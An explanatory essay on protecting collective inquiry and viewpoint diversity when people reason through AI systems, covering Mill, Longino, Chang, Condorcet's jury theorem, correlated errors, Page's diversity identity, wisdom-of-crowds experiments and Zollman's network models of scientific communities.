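# Protecting collective inquiry and diversity of viewpoints when people reason through AI systems

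## What collective inquiry is and why it is worth protecting

Collective inquiry means finding things out together by dividing the work, exchanging reasons and checking one another. Science is the largest example, but courts, newsrooms, committees and online communities do it too. Philosophers study it in social epistemology, the branch of the theory of knowledge that deals with what people learn from and with others. The subject now matters more in practice because many people search, write and take advice through a few AI systems, so a change in how those systems answer can alter what whole communities read and believe.

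### A jury and an encyclopedia

A jury is a small example of collective inquiry. Twelve people hear the same witnesses and then settle one question about events that none of them saw. One juror noticed that a witness hesitated over the time. Another drives the road in question every day and doubts that anyone could cover it in ten minutes. Discussion combines what they know and exposes bad inferences, so the verdict can rest on more than any juror had in mind when the trial ended. Discussion can also ruin the verdict. If eleven jurors defer to the first confident speaker, the court receives twelve votes that rest on one person's judgment and can't tell this from the count.

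Wikipedia is a large, open encyclopedia written by volunteers, most of whom never meet. They divide up the subjects, cite published sources, argue on each article's discussion page and undo one another's changes, and no final verdict ends the process. An error can last for years if every editor who might catch it relies on the same faulty source.

Both groups work better with some epistemic pluralism, which means that a community has several live viewpoints, methods or sources on a question. A view is "live" if somebody takes it seriously enough to develop and defend it. A jury has pluralism while its members still take two accounts of the evening seriously, and an article has it while its editors read different literatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* says the idea has roots in American pragmatism. William James held in 1909 that reality itself is plural,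 while John Dewey argued that having diverse disciplines that coordinate benefits knowledge and society. The definition here needs only something like Dewey's claim, which concerns how people organise their work.

### Mill and Peirce on keeping questions open

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that human judgment is fallible and that anyone who silences an opinion acts as if he could not be wrong. If the silenced opinion is true, people lose the truth. If it is partly true, they lose the part that their own view lacks. If it is wholly false, people no longer have to defend the true belief against it, so they forget the reasons for that belief and end up holding it as a prejudice.

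Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) that Mill meant this to apply to any kind of truth claim, although he argued it in a political essay. She also contrasts him with Karl Popper, who thought criticism served to eliminate false theories, whereas Mill thought it improved both beliefs and the reasons behind them. If criticism only eliminates errors, a community that already has the right answer can dismiss its critics. On Mill's account, the community still needs them to improve its reasons, so part of his argument would hold even if people could consult a perfectly accurate oracle.

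Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, arrived at a related rule in the late 1890s. In a passage reproduced in *In the Way of Inquiry • Obstacles* (2015), he says that learning requires a desire to learn, and therefore some dissatisfaction with what one already tends to think. From this he drew a corollary that he wanted written on every wall of the city of philosophy: "Do not block the way of inquiry." He thought claims of absolute certainty block it, as do declarations that something can never be known. A fluent answer can therefore break the rule, just as censorship can, if it looks finished and leaves the reader with no wish to look further.

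One workable reading of Peirce's rule is that nobody should close a question in a way that prevents others from reopening it. The rule cannot mean that every line of research deserves money and time, since no budget can cover them all. Mill's argument also has a gap, because a society may permit every opinion while its members listen to very few.

### Longino's four norms

Longino's own theory addresses that gap. Longino argues in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) that a background assumption has to connect data to a hypothesis, because data often consist of correlations, while a hypothesis asserts a cause, and no rule of logic leads from one to the other. Suppose hospital records show that patients who took a drug recovered more often. The records support the claim that the drug works, but only if doctors did not give it mainly to the healthier patients. People who share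 such an assumption may never notice that they are making it, so people who do not share it have to check it.

Criticism does this work only under certain conditions, and Longino names four.

- Venues: the community has publicly recognised forums where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
- Uptake: the community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism. Merely putting up with dissenters does not suffice.
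- Shared standards: members judge claims by public standards, which let a critic show why an objection matters to the community's aims. Members can criticise and revise the standards too.
- Tempered equality of intellectual authority: any perspective can contribute, and agreement does not come from political or economic power or from shutting people out.

An observer can check a real community against this list. Wikipedia has venues in its discussion pages and standards in its sourcing rules. To check for uptake, an observer can read its edit histories, which show whether articles changed after somebody raised a good objection.

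The equality norm is the most controversial of the four. Longino does not ask a community to give everyone equal authority on every matter regardless of training or record. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she adds that participants can lose equal standing if they fail to engage with criticism. This gives a community some defence against bad-faith dissent, such as objections that a company pays for and will never withdraw. But someone has to decide when a critic has stopped engaging, and the people being criticised will be tempted to decide too early.

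Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, made a different criticism in *The Third Way* (2002). He found Longino's positive account fruitful but her favoured version of pluralism "unclear and unmotivated". This leaves the four norms largely intact, since they govern how a community treats objections and do not fix how many rival theories it should keep, but it means that the reason to keep several must come from elsewhere.

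### Chang on toleration and interaction

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, defines pluralism in *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism* (2016) as a commitment to maintain multiple systems of practice in each field. A system of practice includes methods and aims as well as theories. He distinguishes the benefits of tolerating rival systems from the benefits of letting them interact.

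Tolerating rival lines of research is useful even if the researchers ignore each other's work. Nobody can predict which line will succeed, so keeping several open protects against the failure of any one. Different theories also suit different purposes, so a community that wants several things from its science may need several theories.

Interaction between systems brings gains that coexistence alone cannot. People can combine systems for a task that none of them handles alone. Chang's favourite example is satellite navigation, which relies on Newtonian physics for the orbits and quantum mechanics for the atomic clocks, with corrections from relativity. One side can also borrow the other's results. Antoine Lavoisier needed Joseph Priestley's production of oxygen and Henry Cavendish's work on the composition of water for his oxygen chemistry, although both men were opponents who explained burning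 by the release of a substance called phlogiston. Competition also makes it harder for either side to leave a weak argument unexamined.

Chang goes further and argues that chemists gave up phlogiston too soon. Some of them had already linked it to electricity, and if they had kept both the idea and the link, they might have found the electron decades earlier. This is the weakest part of his case because the borrowing did happen, whereas nobody can test what chemists would have found if they had kept phlogiston. He concedes that counterfactual history is difficult to write.

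AI use can damage either kind of benefit without damaging the other. When people each consult a personal assistant, they may keep their many different views but never have to answer one another. If they all consult the same assistant instead, they may still talk constantly, but about views that the assistant has already made similar.

### Three accounts of what makes it good

People who want to protect collective inquiry disagree about why, and their reasons recommend different things once they conflict.

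The most common reason to protect open discussion and a spread of viewpoints is that groups with them get more questions right or notice their mistakes sooner. The Marquis de Condorcet gave this idea a mathematical form in the eighteenth century, assuming, among other things, that voters judge independently. This reason for protection depends on results, so if an AI system answered some class of questions better than any group could, and people could confirm this, the case for leaving those questions to the group would weaken.

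Another reason is that people owe one another a hearing as equals. A juror whose objection nobody answers has been wronged even if the verdict is correct. The political philosopher David Estlund argues that fairness alone is not enough. A coin toss treats all citizens equally, so anyone who prefers a vote must expect it to decide better. Longino's equality norm falls between these two accounts, because she speaks of duties of inclusion but defends them by saying that a community thinks less well when it arbitrarily excludes a point of view.

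Finally, some people value a plurality of ways of understanding for its own sake. Chang comes close to this view when he argues for keeping five formulations of quantum mechanics, even if they are empirically equivalent, because each gives a different insight and "an additional joy of understanding". The idea is attractive but gives little guidance when variety has drawbacks. For example, a medical school should not teach a refuted treatment as a viable option just to make the curriculum more varied.

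The choice of account affects what counts as evidence. Researchers can measure accuracy and count distinct ideas, but these measurements are mainly relevant to the account that appeals to truth. For example, showing that a committee made better decisions with an AI system does not address a member's complaint that the committee never heard her.

### Relativism and the value of agreement

Epistemic pluralism is a condition of a community. Some critics suspect that it is disguised relativism, but relativism is a claim about truth, namely that each view is true for those who hold it. Someone who thinks that every question has exactly one right answer can still want several candidates kept under consideration until that answer is known. Chang argues that if the leading theory has a 60% chance of being right, it has a 40% chance of being wrong, and it would be odd to destroy the alternatives instead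 of watching whether new evidence favours them.

This does not protect every view either. It excludes theories whose probability is negligible, and Chang's own slogan is that many things go, which is a weaker claim than "anything goes". The philosopher Miriam Solomon has proposed a sharper test, which Longino describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under this test, a community acts irrationally if it discards a theory with empirical successes that no rival can match. The test does not protect theories without such successes. People can disagree about where "negligible" begins, and nobody has a formula for it, but a disagreement about where to set the threshold already assumes that some views fall below it.

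Pluralists need not treat agreement as a failure, as the history of the formula for water shows. When John Dalton proposed his atomic theory in the early nineteenth century, he wrote water as HO, and chemists took about fifty years to agree on H₂O. During that time, by Chang's count, they worked within at least five systems of practice. One relied only on the weights in which substances combine, another on what electricity did to compounds, and a third on the volumes of gases. The other two centred on classifying organic compounds and on the geometry of molecules. In the 1860s the concept of valency, roughly the number of bonds an atom can form, helped chemists to join three of the five and settle the formulas. Variety would not be a good reason to return to HO. But the agreement had a drawback, because organic structural chemists stopped asking why bonds form and break. The electrochemists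 who kept electrical explanations of bonding alive later helped to create physical chemistry.

The purpose of inquiry is to reach agreement of this kind. Peirce even defined truth as the opinion on which all who investigate will eventually agree. But it matters how people reach agreement. For Longino, a consensus qualifies as knowledge if it results from critical dialogue in which all relevant perspectives had a part. Counting opinions cannot distinguish such a consensus from one that arose because everybody asked the same source. Since inquiry aims at agreement, more disagreement is not always better. An AI system that gives both sides of a settled question equal room misinforms its users, a fault that journalists call false balance.

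### How a language model is built, and where people now use one

AI mediation means that people use an AI system instead of directly consulting sources, arguments or colleagues. For example, a Wikipedia editor might ask a chatbot to summarise ten articles and then work from the summary. The system is usually a language model, a statistical program that developers build in stages.

In pre-training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts well which words come next in an enormous body of text, most of it by human authors. The parameters come to hold a great deal of information about the world. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers so that it answers questions helpfully. They also use preference tuning, in which raters score the model's outputs and developers adjust it towards the kind that scores well. Farrell, Gopnik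 and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, put the number of people who supply such ratings in the tens of thousands.

Many products add retrieval, in which software searches the web or a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The model then writes an answer using both those passages and what it learned in training.

Each stage can narrow or widen what reaches the user. The training text contains more of what people write often, raters prefer some answers to others, and the search component picks a handful of documents out of millions. Farrell and colleagues say that a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the outputs. They argue that models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in the training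 text and least accurate about rare or new ones, which could make culture more uniform. They also think developers could use models to bring out the diversity in that text, for instance by having models that encode different perspectives debate each other. Both claims rest on reasoning about how the technology works rather than on measurements.

The same authors wrote in March 2025 that people should not regard large models primarily as intelligent agents. That advice fits some newer systems less well, because developers now build models into systems that browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect future systems to pursue questions without sustained human input. They work for a developer of such systems (at Google DeepMind and Google Research), but their survey of current use is broad.

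They report that conversational models now rival traditional search engines for tasks that require comprehension and synthesis. They also cite an estimate that about 9% of published US news articles are partly or wholly AI-generated, and note that some people now generate entire encyclopedias with models. Millions of people take personal and highly specialised advice from these systems. Developers have built AI peer reviewers and systems meant to do the work of a scientist.

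The 9% figure is the only share among these findings, and it measures what newspapers print, not how much people rely on a model when they form a view. It does show that someone who has never used a chatbot may already be reading text that one wrote. Marchal and colleagues also point to early research in which models affected people's political beliefs and choice of words. Individuals have always depended on others for most of what they know, but it is new for so many to depend on the same few intermediaries.

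### Who has the task

Four kinds of actor can help protect collective inquiry. Developers choose the training text, the instructions to raters, the retrieval system and the default style of answer. Institutions such as universities, courts, journals and public agencies decide which systems to buy and what rules apply to their use. Groups, from small committees to communities of editors, can decide whether members write down their own views before or after consulting a model. Evaluators (academic researchers, auditors and public testing bodies) measure the effects, and their findings are more credible when the evaluators do not depend on the developer for access or money.

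It makes sense for all of them to learn the conditions under which groups inquire well, then measure how AI use affects those conditions, and only then act. An editor who skips the first two steps may notice that contributors' drafts have begun to sound alike and ask for more varied wording. The drafts will then differ in style but may all still make the same argument from the same three sources.

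## When many judgments are better than one

Several people's judgments are worth more than one person's if their mistakes differ enough to cancel out. Mathematicians can calculate this gain fairly exactly, and how quickly it disappears when people make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct regardless of how the group votes. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right and that this chance is above one half. He also assumed that the voters are independent, meaning that learning whether one voter is right does not help to predict whether another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

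If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation gives about 75% for 11 voters and 98% for 101. Voters who are each right only 51% of the time can also reach 98%, but only in a group of about 10,000. The effect reverses when each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of 11 voters is right only about 25% of the time, which is worse than one voter alone.

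The assumption of equal ability matters too. Suppose a judge who is right 80% of the time decides by majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. The panel is right only 74% of the time, so she would do better alone. If her colleagues are each right 70% of the time, the panel is right 83% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats unequal competence as the main threat to the claim that larger groups judge better. One defence of large groups is that nobody knows in advance who the weak members are, so a rule for excluding them may remove the wrong people.

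### Common causes

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it does not make their votes independent in Condorcet's sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, votes also correlate when they have common causes. Jurors hear the same witnesses, use the same concepts and sit in the same hot room. If one juror is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

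Suppose instead that the evidence is sound in three-quarters of trials, and each juror then has a 70% chance of being right. In the remaining quarter, a convincing witness lies and the chance falls to 30%. Each juror is still right 60% of the time overall, and the jurors never speak to one another. But a jury of 11 is now right about 71% of the time, compared with about 75% for 11 independent jurors. No jury, however large, can exceed 75%, because a huge jury is almost certain to be right when the evidence is sound and almost certain to be wrong when the witness lies.

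The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this result. If voters are more often in favourable circumstances than in equally unfavourable ones, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off below certainty. The limit depends on how often the evidence and other influences that voters share favour the correct answer. If voters each consult the same AI model before they vote, even in private, the model becomes another shared influence.

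### The effective number of judgments

Error correlation, written r, is the degree to which judges err in the same direction on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. Suppose n judges each estimate a quantity. Their errors have the same spread and each pair has the same correlation. The variance of their average, which measures how widely it scatters around its typical value, is then the variance of one judge multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For independent judges the multiplier is simply 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgments, that is, how many independent judges would produce an equally accurate average:

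effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For a thousand judges with r = 0.1, this is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 9.9. The table gives other cases.

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r. A correlation of 0.1 hardly matters in a group of five, but in a group of a thousand it means that the last 900 judges add almost nothing. An organiser gains more by lowering the correlation than by adding people. A hundred judges with r = 0.05 count for about 17 independent judges, which is more than a thousand judges with r = 0.1 count for.

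*Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, a study of face matching, illustrates the effect on a small scale. Participants judged the same faces three times. Combining one person's three answers improved accuracy over a single answer, but combining different people's answers improved it more. One would expect this if a person's repeated judgments share errors that different people's judgments do not.

The formula deals only with scatter. If every judge guesses 20 kilos too high on every question, the average is also 20 kilos too high, and more judges won't help. The formula is also exact for averages but only approximate for votes. In the example of the lying witness, the correlation between two jurors is 0.125, so by the formula the effective number of jurors can't exceed 8. But a majority vote of a very large jury is about as accurate as a majority vote of 11 independent jurors.

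### Page's identity

Scott Page, a political scientist and economist at the University of Michigan, popularised a formula that connects a group's accuracy with the diversity of its estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose three people guess the weight of a crate as 80, 100 and 135 kilos, and the truth is 100. The average guess is 105, so its squared error is 5² = 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 0 and 1,225, which average 541.7. The squared distances of the guesses from 105 are 625, 25 and 900, which average 516.7. The difference between these two averages is 25, the same as the squared error of the average guess.

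This is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers, whether or not the people who gave them were independent or honest. Since a variance is never negative, the squared error of the average cannot exceed the average squared error of the individuals. This guarantee is modest because it compares the group only with a randomly chosen member. In the example, the second person guessed exactly right and did better than the group.

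Under the formula, more diversity guarantees less error only if the average individual error stays the same, and changing an estimate usually changes both diversity and average individual error. If the third person had guessed 165 instead of 135, the group would have been more diverse but less accurate. The variance would have risen from 516.7 to 1,316.7, but the average individual error would have risen further, to 1,541.7, increasing the group's squared error from 25 to 225.

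A less accurate member can also improve the group's average. Suppose the original guesses of 80 and 135 stay, but someone who guesses 85 replaces the person who guessed 100. The new guess is less accurate than the old one, but the group's average is now exactly 100. The group needs errors that offset one another, but we can't use the identity to tell whose errors will do this until someone knows the truth.

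### Can diverse groups beat the ablest people?

Page and the economist Lu Hong went further in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They argued that a randomly chosen team can solve problems better than a team of the best individual performers. Their claim doesn't rely on averaging. Becker (2018) points out in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that two poor estimates can average out to a good one, but two poor solutions to a problem may not combine into a good solution.

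In Hong and Page's simulation, solvers searched for a high value on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value. Each solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12, for example 3, 7 and 10. It checked the points at those distances ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three steps led to an improvement. The members of a team took turns, each starting where the last had stopped, until none of them could improve the result. Random teams of ten beat teams of the ten best individual solvers by about two points on a scale of 100. The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

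They also proved a theorem. It assumes that one type of solver is the best on average but sometimes gets stuck, and that wherever any solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other type in the population can make progress. The top performers chosen from a large enough pool will all be copies of the best type, so they will all get stuck in the same places. A large enough random team will have a member who can make progress wherever the others get stuck, so it will reach the best solution.

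The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called these arguments "fundamentally flawed". She objected that the theorem has almost no content beyond its assumptions, because it compares a team that by assumption has every needed skill with a team of clones. She also argued that the random teams in the simulation succeeded because of their randomness rather than their diversity, since randomness often helps a search procedure. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that random selection is just one way to assemble a team with varied step lengths, and that this variety explains the success.

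Singer's reply is convincing about the simulation, but it does not answer the complaint about the theorem, and that complaint is largely correct. An easy theorem can still be useful if its assumptions describe real teams, but this one assumes a team made up of copies of one person, which no real team is. The theorem also gives no result for small teams.

Patrick Grim and colleagues tested how much the simulation depends on its random values. In real problems, similar solutions often have similar merits. For example, a slightly thicker beam makes a bridge slightly stronger. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points more similar values, teams of the best solvers overtook the random teams. They also found that the best solver on one of the original random circles was not reliably good on the next. "Ability" in the original model was therefore closer to a good fit with one particular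 problem than to expertise in the usual sense. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated and analysed Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. They concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models provide no reliable evidence of when it does.

A second expert with the same training may add less than a weaker colleague who approaches the problem differently, provided the team can recognise the colleague's suggestion as an improvement. The simulated solvers always could, because they all saw the same value for each solution, but members of a real committee often disagree about whether a suggestion is an improvement. The model also concerns diversity in methods of solving problems. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, an announcement of the 2004 paper, notes that "diversity"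 there did not necessarily mean differences in race, gender, age or life experience. Whether such differences bring different methods to a given task is a separate, empirical question.

### What happens when people see one another's answers

All of this leaves open whether people should see one another's judgments before finalizing their own. Two well-known experiments seem to support opposite answers.

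Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, recruited 144 students at ETH Zürich, who sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006, and gave five successive estimates for each. They saw no one else's answers for two of the questions, the group's average from the previous round for another two, and everyone's estimates for the remaining two. The researchers paid them for accuracy in every round but not for agreeing.

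When students saw others' answers, their estimates converged sharply, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, so someone who consulted the group would have been more likely to look in the wrong place. The students took agreement as a sign of accuracy and became more confident than those who had not seen others' answers.

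*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a larger online experiment with 1,360 people, which Becker also describes in his dissertation. Participants looked at pictures and estimated, for instance, the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. They answered three times. Some were in 13 decentralised networks of 40 people, where everyone had the same number of contacts, and others were in 13 centralised networks of the same size, where one person had far more contacts than the rest. Between rounds, network members saw the average answer of their own contacts. People in eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anybody else's.

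In the decentralised networks, the spread of the estimates fell by 43%, much as in Zürich. But individual error fell by 23%, the error of the group's median by 12% and the error of its mean by 10%. In the centralised networks, the group improved if the central person's first estimate lay on the side of the truth and got worse if it lay on the other side.

The three guesses about the crate show how the same behaviour can lead to each of these outcomes.

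- Everyone moves halfway towards the group average of 105. The guesses become 92.5, 102.5 and 120. The variance falls from 516.7 to 129.2, but the average is still 105 and the group's squared error is still 25.
- The person who guessed 100 stays put, while the other two move halfway towards the average. The new average is about 104.2, and the squared error falls to 17.4.
- The other two move halfway towards the person who guessed 135. The average rises to 120, and the squared error rises to 400.

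The second case is close to what Becker and colleagues think happened in their decentralised networks. People whose first answers were more accurate changed them less, even after the researchers adjusted for how far each person's answer was from their contacts' answers. Accurate people therefore pulled the average towards the truth. Groups in which this pattern was stronger improved more.

### Why the two experiments differ

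The students in Lorenz and colleagues' Zürich study saw either everybody's answers or the average of all of them, so no student was more central than another. The shape of the network therefore cannot explain why the Zürich groups failed to improve, or why their results differed from those of Becker and colleagues.

The Zürich study's small size probably explains part of the result. Becker simulated the process with data from earlier experiments and argues that the study was too small to detect the expected improvement. The figures the students saw may also have mattered. Many students didn't know the right order of magnitude, and a few enormous guesses inflated the average. For the murder question, the correct answer was 198, but the arithmetic mean of the first guesses was 838. Lorenz and colleagues report that the groups' collective error declined slightly, especially when students saw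 the average. They suggest that the inflated averages happened to pull up typical guesses, which were too low. On other questions, the same feedback could have made the guesses worse.

The two teams also disagree about what counts as damage. Lorenz and colleagues count lost diversity and unearned confidence, whereas Becker and colleagues count error. Their results on error are closer than a reader would expect from the papers' titles, because neither team found that equal influence made the group's estimate significantly worse. By Page's identity, if diversity falls while the collective error stays the same, average individual error must have fallen too. The psychologist Simon Farrell reanalysed the Zürich data and confirmed that individual error had fallen. Whether the exchange did harm therefore depends on who uses the answers. The students ended up with better personal estimates, but a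 minister who wanted to know how uncertain to be would have learned more from the estimates they made before the exchange.

The improvement in the group's estimate is also less reliable than that in individual estimates. In Becker's second experiment, on financial forecasts, individuals again became more accurate, but the group mean did not noticeably improve. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on both how centralised it is and how people's first estimates are distributed around the truth. This fits the evidence better than any general rule for or against letting people see one another's answers.

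*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found that groups can easily go wrong on questions that have one correct answer but suggest a compelling wrong one. If most members start with the same mistake, exchanging answers mainly shows them that others agree.

### Questions to put to any group

**Who judged first?** If members wrote down their own answers before they heard anyone else's, including an AI system's, an observer can compare those answers with the final ones and see how much the group initially disagreed. Nobody can recover this information later without a record of the first answers. It also matters who spoke first and how many people heard them. A respected chair who opens the meeting with her own view is much like the central person in Becker and colleagues' networks, and the group will do about as well as her first guess.

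**What did they share?** This covers what members had in common beforehand and what they exchanged. Common sources matter even if the members never met, because ten reports that trace back to one survey provide little more evidence than one report. Asking each member what they read or consulted makes it possible to count the sources as well as the people.

Discussion can help or hurt a group's judgment, depending on what members exchange. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation makes people more alike because each takes in the others' sources. A juror gains much more evidence from learning why another juror doubts the witness than from learning only that nine others favour acquittal. Both experiments above involved only numbers, so they show little about exchanging reasons. In an experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, which Becker cites, small groups that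 talked produced more accurate estimates than large groups of independent individuals, and giving arguments was an important part of the discussion. Agreement is therefore better evidence when members have exchanged reasons than when they have exchanged only verdicts.

**How did the group combine its answers?** The method can matter as much as who is in the group. When Lorenz and colleagues took an ordinary average of the Zürich students' first guesses, the result was closer to the truth than an individual guess in only 21.3% of cases. When they averaged the logarithms of the guesses, which limits the effect of a few huge numbers, the figure was 77.1%. For the murder question, the logarithmic method gives 174 and the ordinary average gives 838, while the true figure was 198. A group should choose its method before it sees the answers, or members can pick whichever method gives the result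 they like. If one person or an AI system writes the summary, readers should be able to see the individual answers too, because a summary of only the majority view leaves out how many people disagreed and why.

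## How much members should share, and how long rival ideas should be kept

Unlike jurors, who decide once after hearing the evidence, researchers have to choose what to work on long before the evidence is complete, and they learn of one another's results along the way. A research community therefore has to decide how to divide its effort among rival ideas and how quickly its members should share what they find.

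### Dividing the work

Chang's argument for keeping several lines of research open does not settle how many people should work on each. Philip Kitcher raised that problem in 1990, calling it the division of cognitive labour.

Suppose ten chemists want to make a new drug and can use method A or method B. If n of them work on A, it succeeds with probability 0.7n/(n + 2). For B, the probability is 0.4n/(n + 2). A is more likely to succeed than B with the same number of chemists, but each extra chemist adds less than the one before. The first chemist on A gives it a 23% chance of success, the second adds about 12 points, and the tenth adds about one. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is as follows.

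| Chemists on A | Chemists on B | Chance that at least one method succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% |
| 9 | 1 | 63.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 64.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 65.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 64.3% |
| 0 | 10 | 33.3% |

A seven-three split is best, but the exact numbers hardly matter, because most of the gain comes from moving the first person to B. The gain also depends on whether A and B succeed or fail independently. If B could work only when A does, perhaps because both need the same doubtful reaction, the seven-three split would succeed only 54% of the time, and all ten chemists should stay on A.

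A chemist who simply wants to use the best method has no reason to switch from A to B. With all ten chemists on A, her team has a 58% chance of success, while alone on B she would have a 13% chance. The lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013) summarise Kitcher's answer to this problem as the claim that scientists who want fame may produce more successful science than scientists who want only the truth.

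Suppose each successful method earns a prize, which its team shares equally. If all ten chemists work on A, each can expect 5.8% of a prize, while the first to move to B can expect 13%. Chemists keep moving until nobody can gain by switching, which leaves seven on A and three on B. Science usually follows the harsher priority rule, which gives credit only to whoever makes a discovery first. If each method is equally likely to come first when both succeed, eight chemists end up on A and two on B. That is slightly too many on A, but much better than all ten.

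The philosopher Michael Strevens argues that the priority rule exists because it benefits society. A second discovery adds little, so it makes sense to reward only the first, and competition for that reward spreads scientists over several methods. His explanation assumes that scientists can roughly judge each method's chances of success and see how many others are using it. The rule also gives scientists a reason to hide their results until they can publish, which seems purely a loss for everyone else.

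### Zollman's two drugs

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results (*The communication structure of epistemic communities*, 2007). He used a model that two economists, Bala and Goyal, had introduced in 1998. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model using doctors who choose between two drugs.

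1. Everyone knows that drug A helps 50% of patients. Drug B is new and actually helps 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. She prescribes B if her belief is above 0.5 and A if it is below.
3. In each round she gives the drug she prefers to 1,000 patients and counts the successes.
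4. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, and revises her belief by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
5. The rounds continue until every doctor prescribes A, or until all of them are almost certain that B is better.

The doctors already know how well A works, so they learn only from patients who take B. If every doctor mistakenly gives up B, they get no new evidence that could correct them.

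This can happen through bad luck alone. About one in ten batches of 1,000 patients will show 480 or fewer successes for B, although the expected number is 501. A batch with exactly 480 lowers a doctor's belief that B is better from 0.52 to 0.48, so the doctor goes back to A. If all ten doctors see every result, that batch on its own also moves every colleague whose belief was between 0.50 and 0.54 back to A. If the doctors form a ring, only the two colleagues next to that doctor see the batch, and the rest go on testing B.

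Zollman compared rings, wheels (a ring plus one member in contact with everybody) and complete networks, each with three to ten members, and then every possible network of six members. More connections made a community quicker to settle on an option but less likely to settle on the better one.

### Disagreement that lasts long enough

Zollman argued in a later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), that the ring helps because doctors keep testing both options for longer. Transient diversity is disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement. Either limited information or stubbornness can produce it. If doctors start with extreme beliefs, one bad batch of results does not change their minds, even when they see all the results.

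But the two remedies fail when combined. When Zollman combined extreme beliefs with limited information, the disagreement never ended and the community failed to converge on the truth, because a stubborn doctor who also hears very little has no reason to change their mind.

Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Palmer, reported that he could find no bacteria in the human stomach. Zollman says that the wide acceptance of this result led researchers to drop the bacterial explanation too early. Decades later, others showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of ulcers. But a computer-aided search of the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study suggests that researchers had already abandoned the idea, which weakens the example. They may still have given it up too soon, but Palmer's result would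 not be the reason.

### How hard the problem has to be

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the 2007 model with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times per setting. With ten doctors and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points once B helped 51% of patients, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 doctors and B helping 50.1% of patients, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Only smaller batches made the ring more useful, because small batches mislead more often.

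Sharing less therefore helps only when the options are very similar, the group is small and each batch of data is small. The ring was never less accurate, but in most of the settings it was slower without being more accurate.

The first condition also limits how much the group can lose. When B helps 50.1% of patients and A helps 50%, a doctor who wrongly stays with A helps one fewer patient per thousand. When the difference is large enough to matter to a single clinic, everyone finds it anyway. A small difference still matters when it applies to a great many people, since one patient per thousand is 10,000 patients out of ten million.

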